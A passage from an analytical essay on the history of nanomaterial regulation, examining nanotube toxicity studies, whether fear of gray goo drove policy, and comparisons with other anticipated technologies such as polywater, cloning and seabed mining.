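Evaluating a single substance can take most of a decade. German agencies began examining nanoscale zinc oxide in 2017. In 2024 they concluded that the forms they had studied were about as toxic to aquatic life as other zinc compounds (Bergeson and Hutton 2024, *UBA Concludes REACH Evaluation of Environmental Aspects of Nano Zinc Oxide*). The evaluation of other risks was due to continue until at least December 2025.

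The EU's nanomaterials observatory publishes two studies a year on what is still unknown about nanomaterials. A 2025 study covered how to detect carbon nanomaterials in living tissue and the environment, which researchers must be able to do before they can measure anyone's exposure. *EUON Study Identifies Knowledge Gaps on Nanomaterials Used in Flame Retardants* (Bergeson, 2026) describes another study, released in September 2026.

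Nobody has good figures for the overall cost, but R-Nano, the French register, gives a rough idea of the paperwork. It received about 10,400 reports a year in its first five years. If each took one working day to prepare, companies and laboratories spent about 47 person-years annually on them. That is little time for a whole country, but too much for data that ANSES mostly could not use.

The benefits are even harder to measure, and no reliable estimate exists of how many illnesses the rules have prevented. Regulators count dossiers, notices and missing data rather than health outcomes. A cancer from inhaled fibres can take decades to appear, and many employers would presumably have installed filters even without the rules.

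The most plausible harms from engineered nanomaterials are illnesses caused by carbon nanotubes, because some of them are long, stiff and durable, like asbestos. In October 2024 the EU classified certain multi-walled tubes as presumed human carcinogens, some 20 years after the first worrying experiments on rodents. European employers must now replace these tubes where they can, and otherwise enclose the process or limit exposure by other means. The classification covers tubes at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long. American rules also cover much thinner tubes, including a grade only 4 to 13 nanometres across. Thin tubes may be less dangerous because they tend to bend and tangle, but the EPA limits exposure to them before it is known whether they are.

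One recent measurement suggests that exposure can be kept low. The manufacturer OCSiAl commissioned Austrian researchers to test whether shredding old batteries releases its single-walled carbon nanotubes. Shredding did release them, but the air contained less than the 1 microgram per cubic metre that the US workplace-safety institute recommends as a limit. The tests took place in a laboratory, and the researchers said they would need measurements from real recycling plants before drawing general conclusions.

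### Too weak, or the wrong category?

People who think the rules are too weak have plenty of evidence. The EU took nine years after first defining nanomaterials to require nano-specific data under REACH, and many companies then failed to provide it. ANSES wants the 50 per cent threshold lowered because a material with a smaller share of nanoparticles may still be harmful. The concern is sensible, but the Commission replies that regulators can act against such a material without calling it a nanomaterial. The ban on E171 supports this reply, but regulators must first know of a possible hazard, and a material below the threshold does not trigger the reporting that might reveal one.

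Manufacturers make the opposite complaint. Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), two associations of pigment makers, respond to the German review by saying that their products are not nanotechnology. Many pigments have consisted of tiny particles for decades or centuries, and became nanomaterials only when the EU defined the word. The associations argue that old safety studies should still count because they used essentially the same powders, and that new requirements would mostly lead to more animal tests. They also deny that paint or plastics makers create nanoforms by accident, since breaking up the particles would take far more energy than these companies normally use. If they are right about this, the loophole for such companies is unimportant, and closing it could mean checking millions of finished articles for very little benefit.

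The argument about old studies is sound where a company can show that its powder has not changed. The associations' claim that the dossiers have "no data gaps" is much less convincing, because the associations' members wrote many of the dossiers and the authorities who read them disagree.

Some workplace-safety experts, who unlike pigment manufacturers have no commercial interest in the matter, also doubt that the category is useful. *Do we need a legal definition for "nanomaterials"* (Packroff 2020) sets out the position of Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, which sees no need for a uniform category of nanomaterials in workplace law. *Nanomaterials and occupational safety and health*, from KAN, a German body that represents safety interests in standard-setting, explains why. Employers can normally keep ordinary nanoscale dust below 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre with the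 measures that German law already requires for dust. Durable, inhalable fibres are the hard problem. The American limit for carbon nanotubes, which are also nanomaterials, is 500 times lower than that figure.

The best criticism of the definition is that size is a reasonable guide to which materials need a closer look but a bad guide to which ones are dangerous. For fibres, shape and durability matter more. German agencies are considering whether to propose an EU restriction on all cancer-causing fibres that persist in the body, are longer than 5 micrometres and thinner than 3, and are more than three times as long as they are wide. The restriction would apply to many carbon nanotubes, and also to fibres 20 times as thick as the definition allows.

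## Did fear of gray goo produce these rules, or a public backlash?

The rules on engineered nanomaterials concern powders and fibres, and nobody wrote them to stop self-replicating machines. Fear of gray goo, an imaginary danger, may still have helped produce them by accident, if it led people to ask whether nanotechnology was safe and they then noticed the powders and fibres. If toxicologists and regulators would have arrived at the same rules anyway, the fear made no difference to them.

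### A novel, a campaign group and a prince

In Crichton's novel "Prey", published in November 2002, a swarm of self-replicating particles escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and hunts people. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) identified the novel as the source of scientists' growing fear of a public backlash. It distinguished reasonable worries, such as the unknown health effects of nanoparticles, from gray goo, which scientists thought ridiculous.

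The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, had called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials months before "Prey" appeared. Its *No Small Matter!* (2002) based the demand on a meeting at EPA that March. Barbara Karn, who directed the agency's nanotechnology research, had invited scientists from Rice University to discuss possible harms. They reported that nanoparticles accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and living cells absorbed them. One of the scientists, Mark Wiesner, asked whether carbon nanotubes were the next best thing to sliced bread "or the next asbestos". He thought the nanotubes posed little threat for the moment because they clumped together, but other researchers were looking for ways to separate them.

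The group also used gray goo when it served its campaign. ETC Group's *The Big Down*, published in January 2003, has a section on "Gray Goo and Green Goo", green goo being runaway living material. According to Semiconductor Digest, the report proposed shutting down all research on molecular manufacturing and pausing the sale of new nanomaterials. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* points out that only four of the report's 80 pages discussed molecular manufacturing.

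Those four pages got most of the publicity. In late April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles had read "The Big Down" and feared gray goo. Times Higher Education's *IoP invites prince to meet 'grey-goo' experts* (2003) mentions reports that he had asked to meet scientists from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, about "enormous environmental and social risks". A year later, in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, the prince wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and that such machines belonged in science fiction. He wanted safety research to keep up with sales, and complained that only about 5 per cent of the EU's nanotechnology research money went to environmental, social and ethical questions.

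David Sainsbury, the science minister, at first said it was not clear that nanotechnology raised any issue that existing regulations did not cover, though the government would look into it (BBC News, *Sainsbury cool on 'nano-nonsense'*, 28 April 2003). That June he asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a full study. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, thought he wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

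The speed of Sainsbury's move is the best evidence that the headlines mattered. But in January 2003 the Better Regulation Task Force, which advised the British government, had already urged ministers to let the public debate the risks of nanotechnology. Some official inquiry was therefore plausible without the prince, though it might have come later and been less prominent.

The academies' report, published in July 2004, dealt with gray goo in an annex. Anthony Seaton, a professor of medicine in the working group, later recalled that its physicists could dismiss the subject from first principles. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) describes an earlier workshop at which many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. No one had shown this, but the working group only needed to know that such machines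 were not a problem for regulators in 2004.

The group spent much more effort on nanoparticles. Since hardly anyone had studied engineered ones, it reasoned from materials that had already harmed people, using asbestos as a guide to nanotubes and air pollution as a guide to rounder particles. Its 21 recommendations included treating nanoparticles and nanotubes as new substances in chemicals law, assessing them before companies put them in consumer products, and naming them on labels. It also wanted to ban the use of free nanoparticles to clean polluted groundwater until scientists knew more about the effects.

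### Nanotubes in rodents

Toxicologists had begun to study nanotubes before the prince's headlines. *Toxicity of Carbon Nanotubes in the Lungs of Mice* (Lam, James and colleagues, 2002) reports a NASA experiment on three nanotube products containing different amounts of leftover metal. The researchers put a single dose of 0.1 or 0.5 milligrams into the windpipes of mice. For comparison, other mice received carbon black, a fairly harmless soot, or quartz, which damages lungs. When the researchers examined the lungs after 7 or 90 days, all three nanotube products had caused granulomas, small knots of immune cells, while carbon black had not.

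For a 30-gram mouse, the larger dose was about 17 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to more than a gram delivered at once into the lungs of a 70-kilogram person. Workers who inhale nanotubes would take in much less at a time, and in smaller clumps.

David Warheit and colleagues at the chemical company DuPont did a similar experiment on rats, with doses of 1 or 5 milligrams of nanotubes per kilogram. They used quartz as the harmful comparison and carbonyl iron as the mild one, and followed the animals for up to three months. About 15 per cent of the rats on the higher dose died within a day because clumps of nanotubes blocked their airways. The survivors had temporary inflammation and scattered granulomas, but the higher dose did not consistently cause more granulomas. Warheit's team therefore doubted that the results were very relevant to people who breathed the material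 at work. The nanotube soot was also impure, with 30 to 40 per cent amorphous carbon and 10 per cent nickel and cobalt, according to the National Research Council.

Both papers appeared in January 2004, but the work was older. The NASA draft is dated 19 February 2002, nine months before "Prey". The year may be a typing error, but even if the draft dates from 2003, the mice in the 90-day group must have received their nanotubes by about 21 November 2002, a few days before the novel went on sale. Denison (2008), a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, found in his files that DuPont sent its results to EPA on 10 April 2003, more than two weeks before the stories about the prince. A 1976 law required the company to report evidence of a substantial risk, regardless of press coverage.

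The best-known comparison of nanotubes with asbestos came in May 2008. Craig Poland and colleagues injected mice in the abdomen with 50 micrograms of long nanotubes, short or tangled nanotubes, or long or short asbestos fibres. They chose the abdomen because its lining resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. Within a week, the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas like those from long asbestos, while the short and tangled ones had caused little. The experiment was too short to detect cancer, and it did not test whether inhaled nanotubes reach the lining around the lungs. But it gave regulators a reason to consider the length of nanotubes, and not only whether a material is nanoscale.

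Seaton was one of Poland's co-authors, so this study was partly a result of the report. In Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of reflections on the report's fifth anniversary, he explained that researchers already working on asbestos and air pollution had formed a group, without dedicated funding, to answer some of the questions the report raised. If the headlines led to the report, they also contributed indirectly to some of the toxicology.

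However, the idea was older than the report. *Science* had run an article called "Nanotubes: The Next Asbestos?" in 1998, two years before Joy's essay. In February 2008, Japanese government scientists published an experiment in which nanotubes caused mesothelioma in most of the mice they injected. The mice were a strain prone to tumours, and the dose was 60 times Poland's, so the result was reason for concern but did not measure the risk to workers. Still, the Japanese team published a few months before Poland and did not need the Royal Society to suggest the experiment.

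### Memories of asbestos and modified crops

Asbestos also explains why insurers became interested. It had cost the industry tens of billions of dollars, largely through claims on policies written decades earlier. That history gave insurers a reason to worry about a new durable fibre, whether or not they were interested in self-replicating machines. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a report on the unknown risks of nanotechnology in 2004. In 2008 the American insurer Continental Western announced that it would exclude nanotubes from its business policies. There is little sign that insurers shaped the rules directly, though losing cover would give any manufacturer a reason to test its product.

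In the United States, the most persistent advocate of regulation was the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Woodrow Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up in 2005. Its list of consumer products that their makers described as using nanotechnology passed 1,000 entries in 2009. Reporters and members of Congress could see from the list that nanomaterials were already on sale. The project also tracked government spending on safety research and polled the public. J. Clarence Davies, who had helped draft the original proposal for the 1976 chemicals law, wrote several of its reports on regulation. The titles of its publications refer to silver, food packaging, vitamins and waste, but not to molecular manufacturing.

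Scientists and officials remembered how European shoppers had rejected genetically modified crops, and thought the same could happen to nanotechnology. Scientific American's *Nanotech* noted that some of the groups that had campaigned against modified food, including ETC, had moved on to nanotechnology. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers on governing nanotechnology and found the comparison with modified crops repeatedly in those from 2003 to 2005. He argued that the same worry led the US government to fund science education and studies of public attitudes.

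Gray goo probably had most of its influence through this memory. Officials did not believe in gray goo, but they thought the public might, so they commissioned studies and talked about safety. On this account, the headlines influenced policy because officials feared a backlash, whether or not one was coming.

### Would the rules have come anyway?

Fear of gray goo had little or no influence on the American restrictions on nanotubes. EPA was discussing the hazards in March 2002, and it would have had to consider nanotubes anyway because it was already required to review new chemicals. Bosso argues more generally that laws and habits from the 1970s shaped how American officials dealt with nanomaterials.

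The British report is more likely to have influenced Europe. Qasim Chaudhry, a government food scientist, credited it with defeating the argument that nanomaterials needed no new rules or testing because they were the same substances as the coarse versions. Andrew Maynard, the chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, said he could not imagine so much activity on safety without it. Both were writing for the Responsible Nano Forum. Their testimony is useful, but people tend to overestimate the importance of efforts they took part in, and Maynard had sent comments to the working group.

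The same collection shows how often governments ignored the report. Britain did not set up the research centre the report recommended. Maynard mentioned 45 sites around the world where people were putting free nanoparticles into soil or groundwater, which the working group had wanted to prohibit. David Santillo of Greenpeace responded to all 21 recommendations, and to the one on labels he wrote "IF ONLY!" Four months later the EU adopted a cosmetics law that requires such labels. The European Commission had held its own workshop on the risks in March 2004, before the British report came out, and the European Parliament pressed for labels in 2009, after the experiments on nanotubes. The British recommendation may have contributed to the law, but the law came five years later and had several other causes.

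The measures on titanium dioxide, which grew out of tumours in rats and worries about damage to DNA, are further still from gray goo.

Fear of gray goo probably made the British inquiry earlier and more prominent, and it may have hastened some European rules. The evidence that it caused any particular rule is weak, consisting mostly of dates and participants' recollections. No one has shown that it moved any official to act who would otherwise have done nothing.

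Historians could find better evidence. Sainsbury's department must have produced papers between April and June 2003, and under Britain's 20-year rule many of them should now be in the National Archives, though letters from the royal family may stay closed. Those papers could show whether officials cited the prince, the task force, or DuPont's rats when they recommended a study. Laboratory records and grant applications would show why the NASA and DuPont teams began their work. Comparing countries would also help. If Japan and Germany, which had no royal headlines, adopted workplace guidance for nanotubes as early as Britain did, the headlines cannot have mattered much to that guidance.

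### Did the public take fright?

Critics of the scare thought it was doing harm. A May 2003 article in the online magazine Spiked complained that scientists were wasting their time on "mythical risks". Time's *Little Worries* reported that many researchers were more afraid of unfounded panic holding back their work than of nanobots. If these critics were right, surveys should show people turning against nanotechnology after the spring of 2003.

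For the Royal Society's inquiry, the polling firm BMRB questioned 1,005 people in Britain in January 2004, nine months after the headlines. Only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could give any definition of it. Of those 190 or so people, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent, or about eight people, expected it to make things worse. Anyone who had heard of gray goo without connecting it with the word "nanotechnology" was unlikely to have turned against the research.

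Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 American adults in 2004. More than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 40 per cent expected the benefits to exceed the risks, and 22 per cent expected the opposite. When interviewers read out a list of risks and asked which was most important to avoid, about a third chose losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices, and about one in eight chose the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots. Because the question mentioned the robots, the result probably overstates how many people worried about them unprompted.

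The European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of a public backlash. In autumn 2002, just before "Prey" was published, 29 per cent of respondents in the EU thought nanotechnology would improve their way of life, 6 per cent thought it would make things worse and 53 per cent did not know. In late 2005 the figures were 40, 5 and 42 per cent. Ten countries joined the EU between the surveys, so the two groups are not quite comparable, and support might have risen faster without the headlines. But a serious backlash would have raised the share of pessimists.

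Terre Satterfield and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2009 from 22 surveys in North America, Europe and Japan. Three times as many people expected the benefits to exceed the risks as expected the reverse, and about 44 per cent were unsure. With so many undecided, opinion could still have changed quickly.

Dan Kahan and colleagues tested how information affects opinions of nanotechnology, in an experiment that the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies helped to publicise. They divided about 1,860 Americans into two groups and gave one a short, balanced account of possible risks and benefits. In the group without the account, people's cultural values made little difference. The researchers estimated that 61 per cent of both individualists who respected hierarchy and egalitarians who valued community thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. In the group that received the account,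 the estimates were 86 per cent of the individualists and 23 per cent of the egalitarians. Balanced information therefore polarised people instead of reassuring them. The experiment did not test gray goo separately, so it cannot show how much a frightening story about replicators would have reduced support.

Research funding did not fall either. US federal spending on nanotechnology grew by more than half between 2005 and 2010. Over the same period, spending on safety research grew from $34.8 million to $91.6 million, according to figures that Bosso took from the Initiative's coordinating office. The office called this a tripling, but it was about a 2.6-fold increase. Molecular manufacturing is the only field that could plausibly have lost funding because of fear of gray goo, and the difficulty of the science probably mattered more.

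The one violent exception came in August 2011, when a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group calling itself Individuals Tending Toward the Wild claimed responsibility and warned in its manifesto of self-replicating nanomachines and gray goo. Its members admired Theodore Kaczynski, the American who had sent bombs to scientists, and opposed modern technology in general. They might have attacked some other field if they had never heard of Drexler, but gray goo seems to have influenced their choice of target.

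### What Drexler regretted

Drexler thought scientists' reactions did more damage than public opinion. In 2004 he told the BBC that he had not expected efforts to calm people down to produce "false scientific denials of feasible technologies" (Rincon, 2004, *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'*). He also said he had underestimated how popular swarms of nanobugs would be in science fiction. In his own article that month, he blamed the resulting "denial and polarisation" for hindering research and discussion.

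Drexler did not regret raising the danger, and still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks. He suggested that the name "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. It would have, but that would also have made the warning less useful. Drexler had a reason to emphasise the harm, since the scientists' denials were directed at his own proposal. His complaint is plausible for the few people who wanted to build nanofactories, but the surveys give no reason to extend it to nanotechnology as a whole.

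By 2009 Jones was making the opposite complaint, that discussion of nanoparticle toxicity was crowding out debate about what more advanced nanotechnologies might do in the long run. He told the Responsible Nano Forum that Britain had started its toxicity research too late, and that the unanswered questions had come to dominate public discussion.

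## Other capabilities that were prepared for and did not arrive

We cannot judge from one case how early preparation usually turns out. Since the 1960s, governments and scientists have also worried about weather weapons, cloned babies, a substance that might thicken the oceans, microbes from the Moon, and mines on the deep seabed. None of these has arrived yet, for reasons that differ from case to case.

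### Weapons made of weather

In the early 1970s people feared that armies would learn to steer hurricanes or set off tidal waves. They had some evidence, because the United States had already tried a milder form of weather warfare. From 1967 to 1972 it secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, hoping to flood it and cause landslides that would bury it. The Carnegie Council's *environmental war* gives the cost as $21.6 million and reports a Pentagon estimate that rainfall was in some instances 30 per cent above average. That is poor evidence that the seeding worked, because monsoon rain varies a great deal anyway and almost any method looks effective if its users pick out the best instances.

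According to the official American account of the treaty that followed, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, such techniques had no major role in military planning but "might be developed in the future". The US government had renounced hostile climate modification in 1972, even if it proved feasible. The Soviet Union and the United States presented identical draft treaties in August 1975. The UN General Assembly approved a revised text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, countries began signing it in May 1977, and the US Senate later consented by 98 votes to none.

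The treaty prohibits hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes and have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another member. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. Hostile rainmaking over one valley for a week could therefore be legal, unless it did serious harm. The treaty also allows research on these techniques.

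The treaty took a few years of diplomats' time and little else, since the two main powers were giving up something their generals hardly valued. No country is known to have used a weather weapon on that scale since, but the physics probably explains this better than the treaty does. A mature hurricane releases heat at well over 100 times the rate at which the world generates electricity. From 1962 to 1983, the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them in Project Stormfury. It gave up after researchers found that unseeded storms went through the same changes as seeded ones.

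The UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* lists 78 states as members of the treaty. They held review conferences in 1984 and 1992, but when the Secretary-General asked whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes. The treaty still has some relevance, since some members consider that it covers the widespread use of herbicides, which armies already possess. In 2024 Nigeria and the EU's member states pledged to consider joining, according to *ENMOD* (Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, 2026).

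### Cloned babies

Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish scientists announced in February 1997, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. People feared that somebody would soon clone a human, which might produce sick children, or healthy ones who had to live as copies of someone else. Dolly was good evidence that cloning could work in mammals, but also that it would be dangerous, because the scientists got only one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

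Governments moved quickly to prevent human cloning. President Clinton barred federal money for it within about a week of the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997. European countries opened a binding protocol against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain passed a criminal law against it in 2001. At the United Nations, nearly every country opposed cloning babies, but the talks broke down over whether to ban cloning embryos for medical research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. The main drawbacks of these efforts were the years of argument and, in some countries, restrictions that also applied to stem-cell research.

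Nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists, and the bans on human reproductive cloning remain in force. The company Clonaid announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced proof. The technique has improved since then. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, and a Chinese team reported two cloned monkeys in 2018, after transferring 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers.

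Bans are probably not the main reason that no one is known to have cloned a human. The United States never passed a federal ban. The House of Representatives voted for one twice but the Senate did not, although the Food and Drug Administration says that anyone attempting human cloning would need its permission. Rules also failed to prevent the gene editing of embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, against his country's rules and the views of most of his colleagues. This happened only about six years after the editing method was invented, whereas human cloning has not arrived after almost 30 years. Practical obstacles and low demand probably matter more than bans. Editing an embryo adds one step to ordinary fertility treatment, while cloning requires many eggs and surrogates and a willingness to see most of the pregnancies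 fail, and few parents want a clone when they could use a donor.

Still, the bans may have held cloning back in a way that is hard to see, because they kept out the respectable fertility clinics that were most likely to have made it safer and cheaper.

### Water that might spread

In the 1960s the Soviet chemist Boris Deryagin reported that water condensed in thin glass or quartz tubes turned into something thick and greasy that froze at about −40°C. In 1969 American chemists published infrared measurements of it, proposed that the molecules had linked into a polymer, and called it polywater. That October F. J. Donahoe, a physicist at a Pennsylvania college, warned in *Nature* that polywater might grow by converting ordinary water, and that if some escaped, it could turn the oceans to syrup and leave the Earth as lifeless as Venus. He called it the most dangerous material on Earth and wanted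 scientists to treat it like a deadly virus until they knew it was safe.

He had no evidence that polywater spread. Other scientists replied within weeks with a strong argument that needed no new experiment. Damp quartz is common in nature, so if polywater were more stable than water and could convert it, the oceans would have turned into polywater long ago.

Nobody imposed controls on polywater. The alarm filled a few pages of a journal, while the research behind it filled hundreds of papers and took several years of many chemists' time. One reason the error lasted was that nobody had ever made more than tiny amounts of the substance. Then Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories compared the infrared spectrum of polywater with that of his own sweat after a game of handball, and found them much alike. The samples were contaminated, and Deryagin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.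 Polywater is now remembered mostly as a story that teachers tell about careless chemistry.

### Microbes from the Moon

NASA's advisers feared that astronauts might bring back lunar organisms to which life on Earth had no resistance. They had no evidence of such organisms, and plenty of evidence that the Moon had no air, no liquid water and intense radiation. But a 1964 National Academy of Sciences conference concluded that nobody could rule out life there, and recommended quarantine. Phoenix later made the same argument about nanofactories, with the big difference that NASA knew almost exactly when the first samples would arrive.

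NASA built a quarantine laboratory in Houston for about $10 million, or about 0.04 per cent of the Apollo programme's cost. The first three crews to walk on the Moon stayed in isolation until about three weeks after leaving its surface. Technicians exposed mice, quail, shrimp, cockroaches and many plants to lunar dust. They found nothing harmful, and the agency dropped the quarantine in 1971.

The Apollo quarantine would probably have failed if the missions had brought back lunar microbes. After Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific, the capsule vented cabin air, and a swimmer opened the hatch to throw in the isolation suits. Equipment in the laboratory also leaked, and about two dozen workers had to go into quarantine. The historian Dagomar Degroot, who went through the archives for a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*, found that officials knew they could not guarantee containment but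 reassured the public anyway.

Guston defends preparation by comparing it to a fire drill, which is useful even if the fire starts elsewhere, but this is true only if somebody notices when the drill goes badly. Later planners could at least learn from the leaks at Houston. Scientists who want to bring rocks back from Mars, where past or present life is much more plausible than on the Moon, still plan to use sealed containers and a high-containment laboratory. NASA had the legal power to quarantine people exposed to extraterrestrial material until 1991, when it repealed the regulation as unnecessary.

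### Mines on the seabed

The first concern about seabed mining was fairness. Potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on the deep ocean floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that rich countries would divide them up and fortify the seabed. He drew on the mining engineer John Mero, who had argued that companies could soon collect these nodules at a profit. That looked even more likely in the 1970s, when mining consortia spent several hundred million dollars on exploration and equipment. In 1978 one of them raised about 800 tonnes of nodules from a depth of some five kilometres.

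Governments negotiated the UN Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982. They declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and designed an authority to license mining there and share the proceeds. The United States rejected the entire convention mainly because it disliked the mining rules. Other governments largely rewrote those rules in 1994 to meet its objections, but it still has not joined. The International Seabed Authority opened in Jamaica that year and now costs its members and contractors around $10 million a year.

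By then the consortia had lost interest. Metal prices had fallen, and mines on land could supply the world more cheaply. Some companies blamed the convention, but American firms had been able to apply for licences under a domestic law since 1980 and did not mine either.

Deep-sea mining may finally be starting in 2026. No company has begun commercial operations anywhere, according to *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa* (Wieffering, 2026). But on 19 November the US government sold two 20-year leases in its own waters to the only bidder, at the minimum price of $3 million each. The company can now survey the areas, but it needs further environmental approval to mine, and three lawsuits have been filed to stop it.

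The bigger test is in international waters. The Seabed Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments want a moratorium, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reports that the Authority's members ended their annual session this summer without agreeing on rules for mining. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had already begun applying to the United States in 2025 for permission to mine under the 1980 law. It expects a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

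The seabed regime is now in use, though in 1995 it could reasonably have been described as preparation for an industry that never arrived. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) discusses the first contentious cases to reach the convention's chamber for seabed disputes, in which two contractors are suing the Authority. But it is not clear that the early start has helped much. Almost 60 years after preparation began, the Authority still has no mining rules, and the country in the greatest hurry to mine is outside the convention because of its original mining provisions.

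### Four reasons for not arriving

These histories suggest four different outcomes, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Outcome | Evidence that would show it | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible from the start | A test finds nothing there, or known facts already rule it out | Polywater; lunar microbes |
| Possible but unwanted | People know how to do it and are free to, but seldom bother | Rainmaking as a weapon |
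| Possibly deterred | People hold back where rules apply and go ahead where they don't | Human cloning |
| Merely late | A pilot version works, and cost or law is the obstacle | Seabed mining |

The cases fit their rows loosely. "Impossible" is a strong word for lunar microbes, which were chemically possible but turned out not to exist. Hurricane weapons belong closer to polywater than to rainmaking, since nobody knows how to make one. Human cloning only partly meets the test for deterrence, because it has not happened in countries without bans either. It is in the deterrence row because it is the only one of the five cases where the rules plausibly made a difference, though low demand could still explain most of the result.

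Molecular manufacturing is harder to classify. Any army or manufacturer would like a working nanofactory, although few would pay for the research. There is also little sign that researchers were deterred. The only rules written specifically for replicators were voluntary, and fear probably slowed the research only slightly.

The remaining possibilities are that molecular manufacturing is impossible, as polywater was, or late, as seabed mining is. Nobody has found a flaw in its physics as decisive as the damp quartz argument against polywater, and there has never been a sample for sceptics to test, as they tested polywater against sweat. Nor has there been a demonstration comparable to the 800 tonnes of nodules from seabed mining. Officials in 1978 could get a rough estimate of what seabed mining would cost, but nobody can give one for a nanofactory, because mechanosynthesis has so far produced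 only a few short chains of atoms. Molecular manufacturing has missed its forecasters' dates and is best described as late by an unknown margin, though it may never arrive.

### Why the famous cases mislead

This section includes these five cases because what people feared has not happened. They can show how warnings fail to come true, but not how often, because the selection excludes warnings that came true.

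The record is also skewed because most preparations that come to nothing are forgotten, and the few that people remember, such as polywater, tend to be the funny ones. Preparation that works can look just as foolish afterwards. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent some hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that could not handle the year 2000. Very little went wrong when the date changed, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. They pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had few failures. The comparison is fair, but Italy also ran software that others had repaired, so even by comparing countries it is hard to say how much of the spending was necessary.

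In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both criteria: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

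Not all of those four false alarms were harmless. In 1976 the US government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and some of them died of complications. But Hansen and Tickner conclude in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter on the same study, that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. They add that the European Environment Agency had earlier asked industry for examples, but no suitable ones emerged.

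The figure of four in 88 does not support such a broad conclusion. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Others were excluded because regulators never acted. Counting only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks gives a false-alarm rate of about one in eight, which is a more useful figure, though still a rough one.

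The finding also depends on which risks count as "real". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the study labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and a claimed statistical association as a proven cause. Cox argues that researchers using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many. This criticism is serious because the risks labelled real are the ones that make precaution look best.

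Another problem is that most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, several by opponents of regulation, so the list reflects what those writers chose to criticize. The lunar quarantine seems to meet both of the study's tests, yet it is not among the four. It cost no industry any money, so nobody had much reason to campaign against it. Polywater and gray goo could not have counted, because no regulator acted on them.

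Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, started from a better list, Edward Lawless's 1977 study of public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971, which was published when many of them were still unresolved. Mazur took 31 of the health warnings and checked them a generation later. According to a review, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 were not. About 42 per cent were therefore false, although with only 31 cases the figure could easily be off by ten or fifteen points.

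Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used to judge which warnings to believe. Warnings were more often valid if they came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often valid if they did not appear amid other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. The nanofactory warning does badly on the first two signs, since it came mainly from advocates and became famous soon after the alarm over genetically modified crops. But these are only tendencies. Rachel Carson was not working at a research institution when she warned about pesticides, and polywater had the backing of well-regarded laboratories.

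Forecasts are easier to sample than warnings because forecasters sometimes publish long lists with dates. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century, including some control of the weather. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct overall, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications. A forecaster's record in one field may therefore be a poor guide to their record in another.

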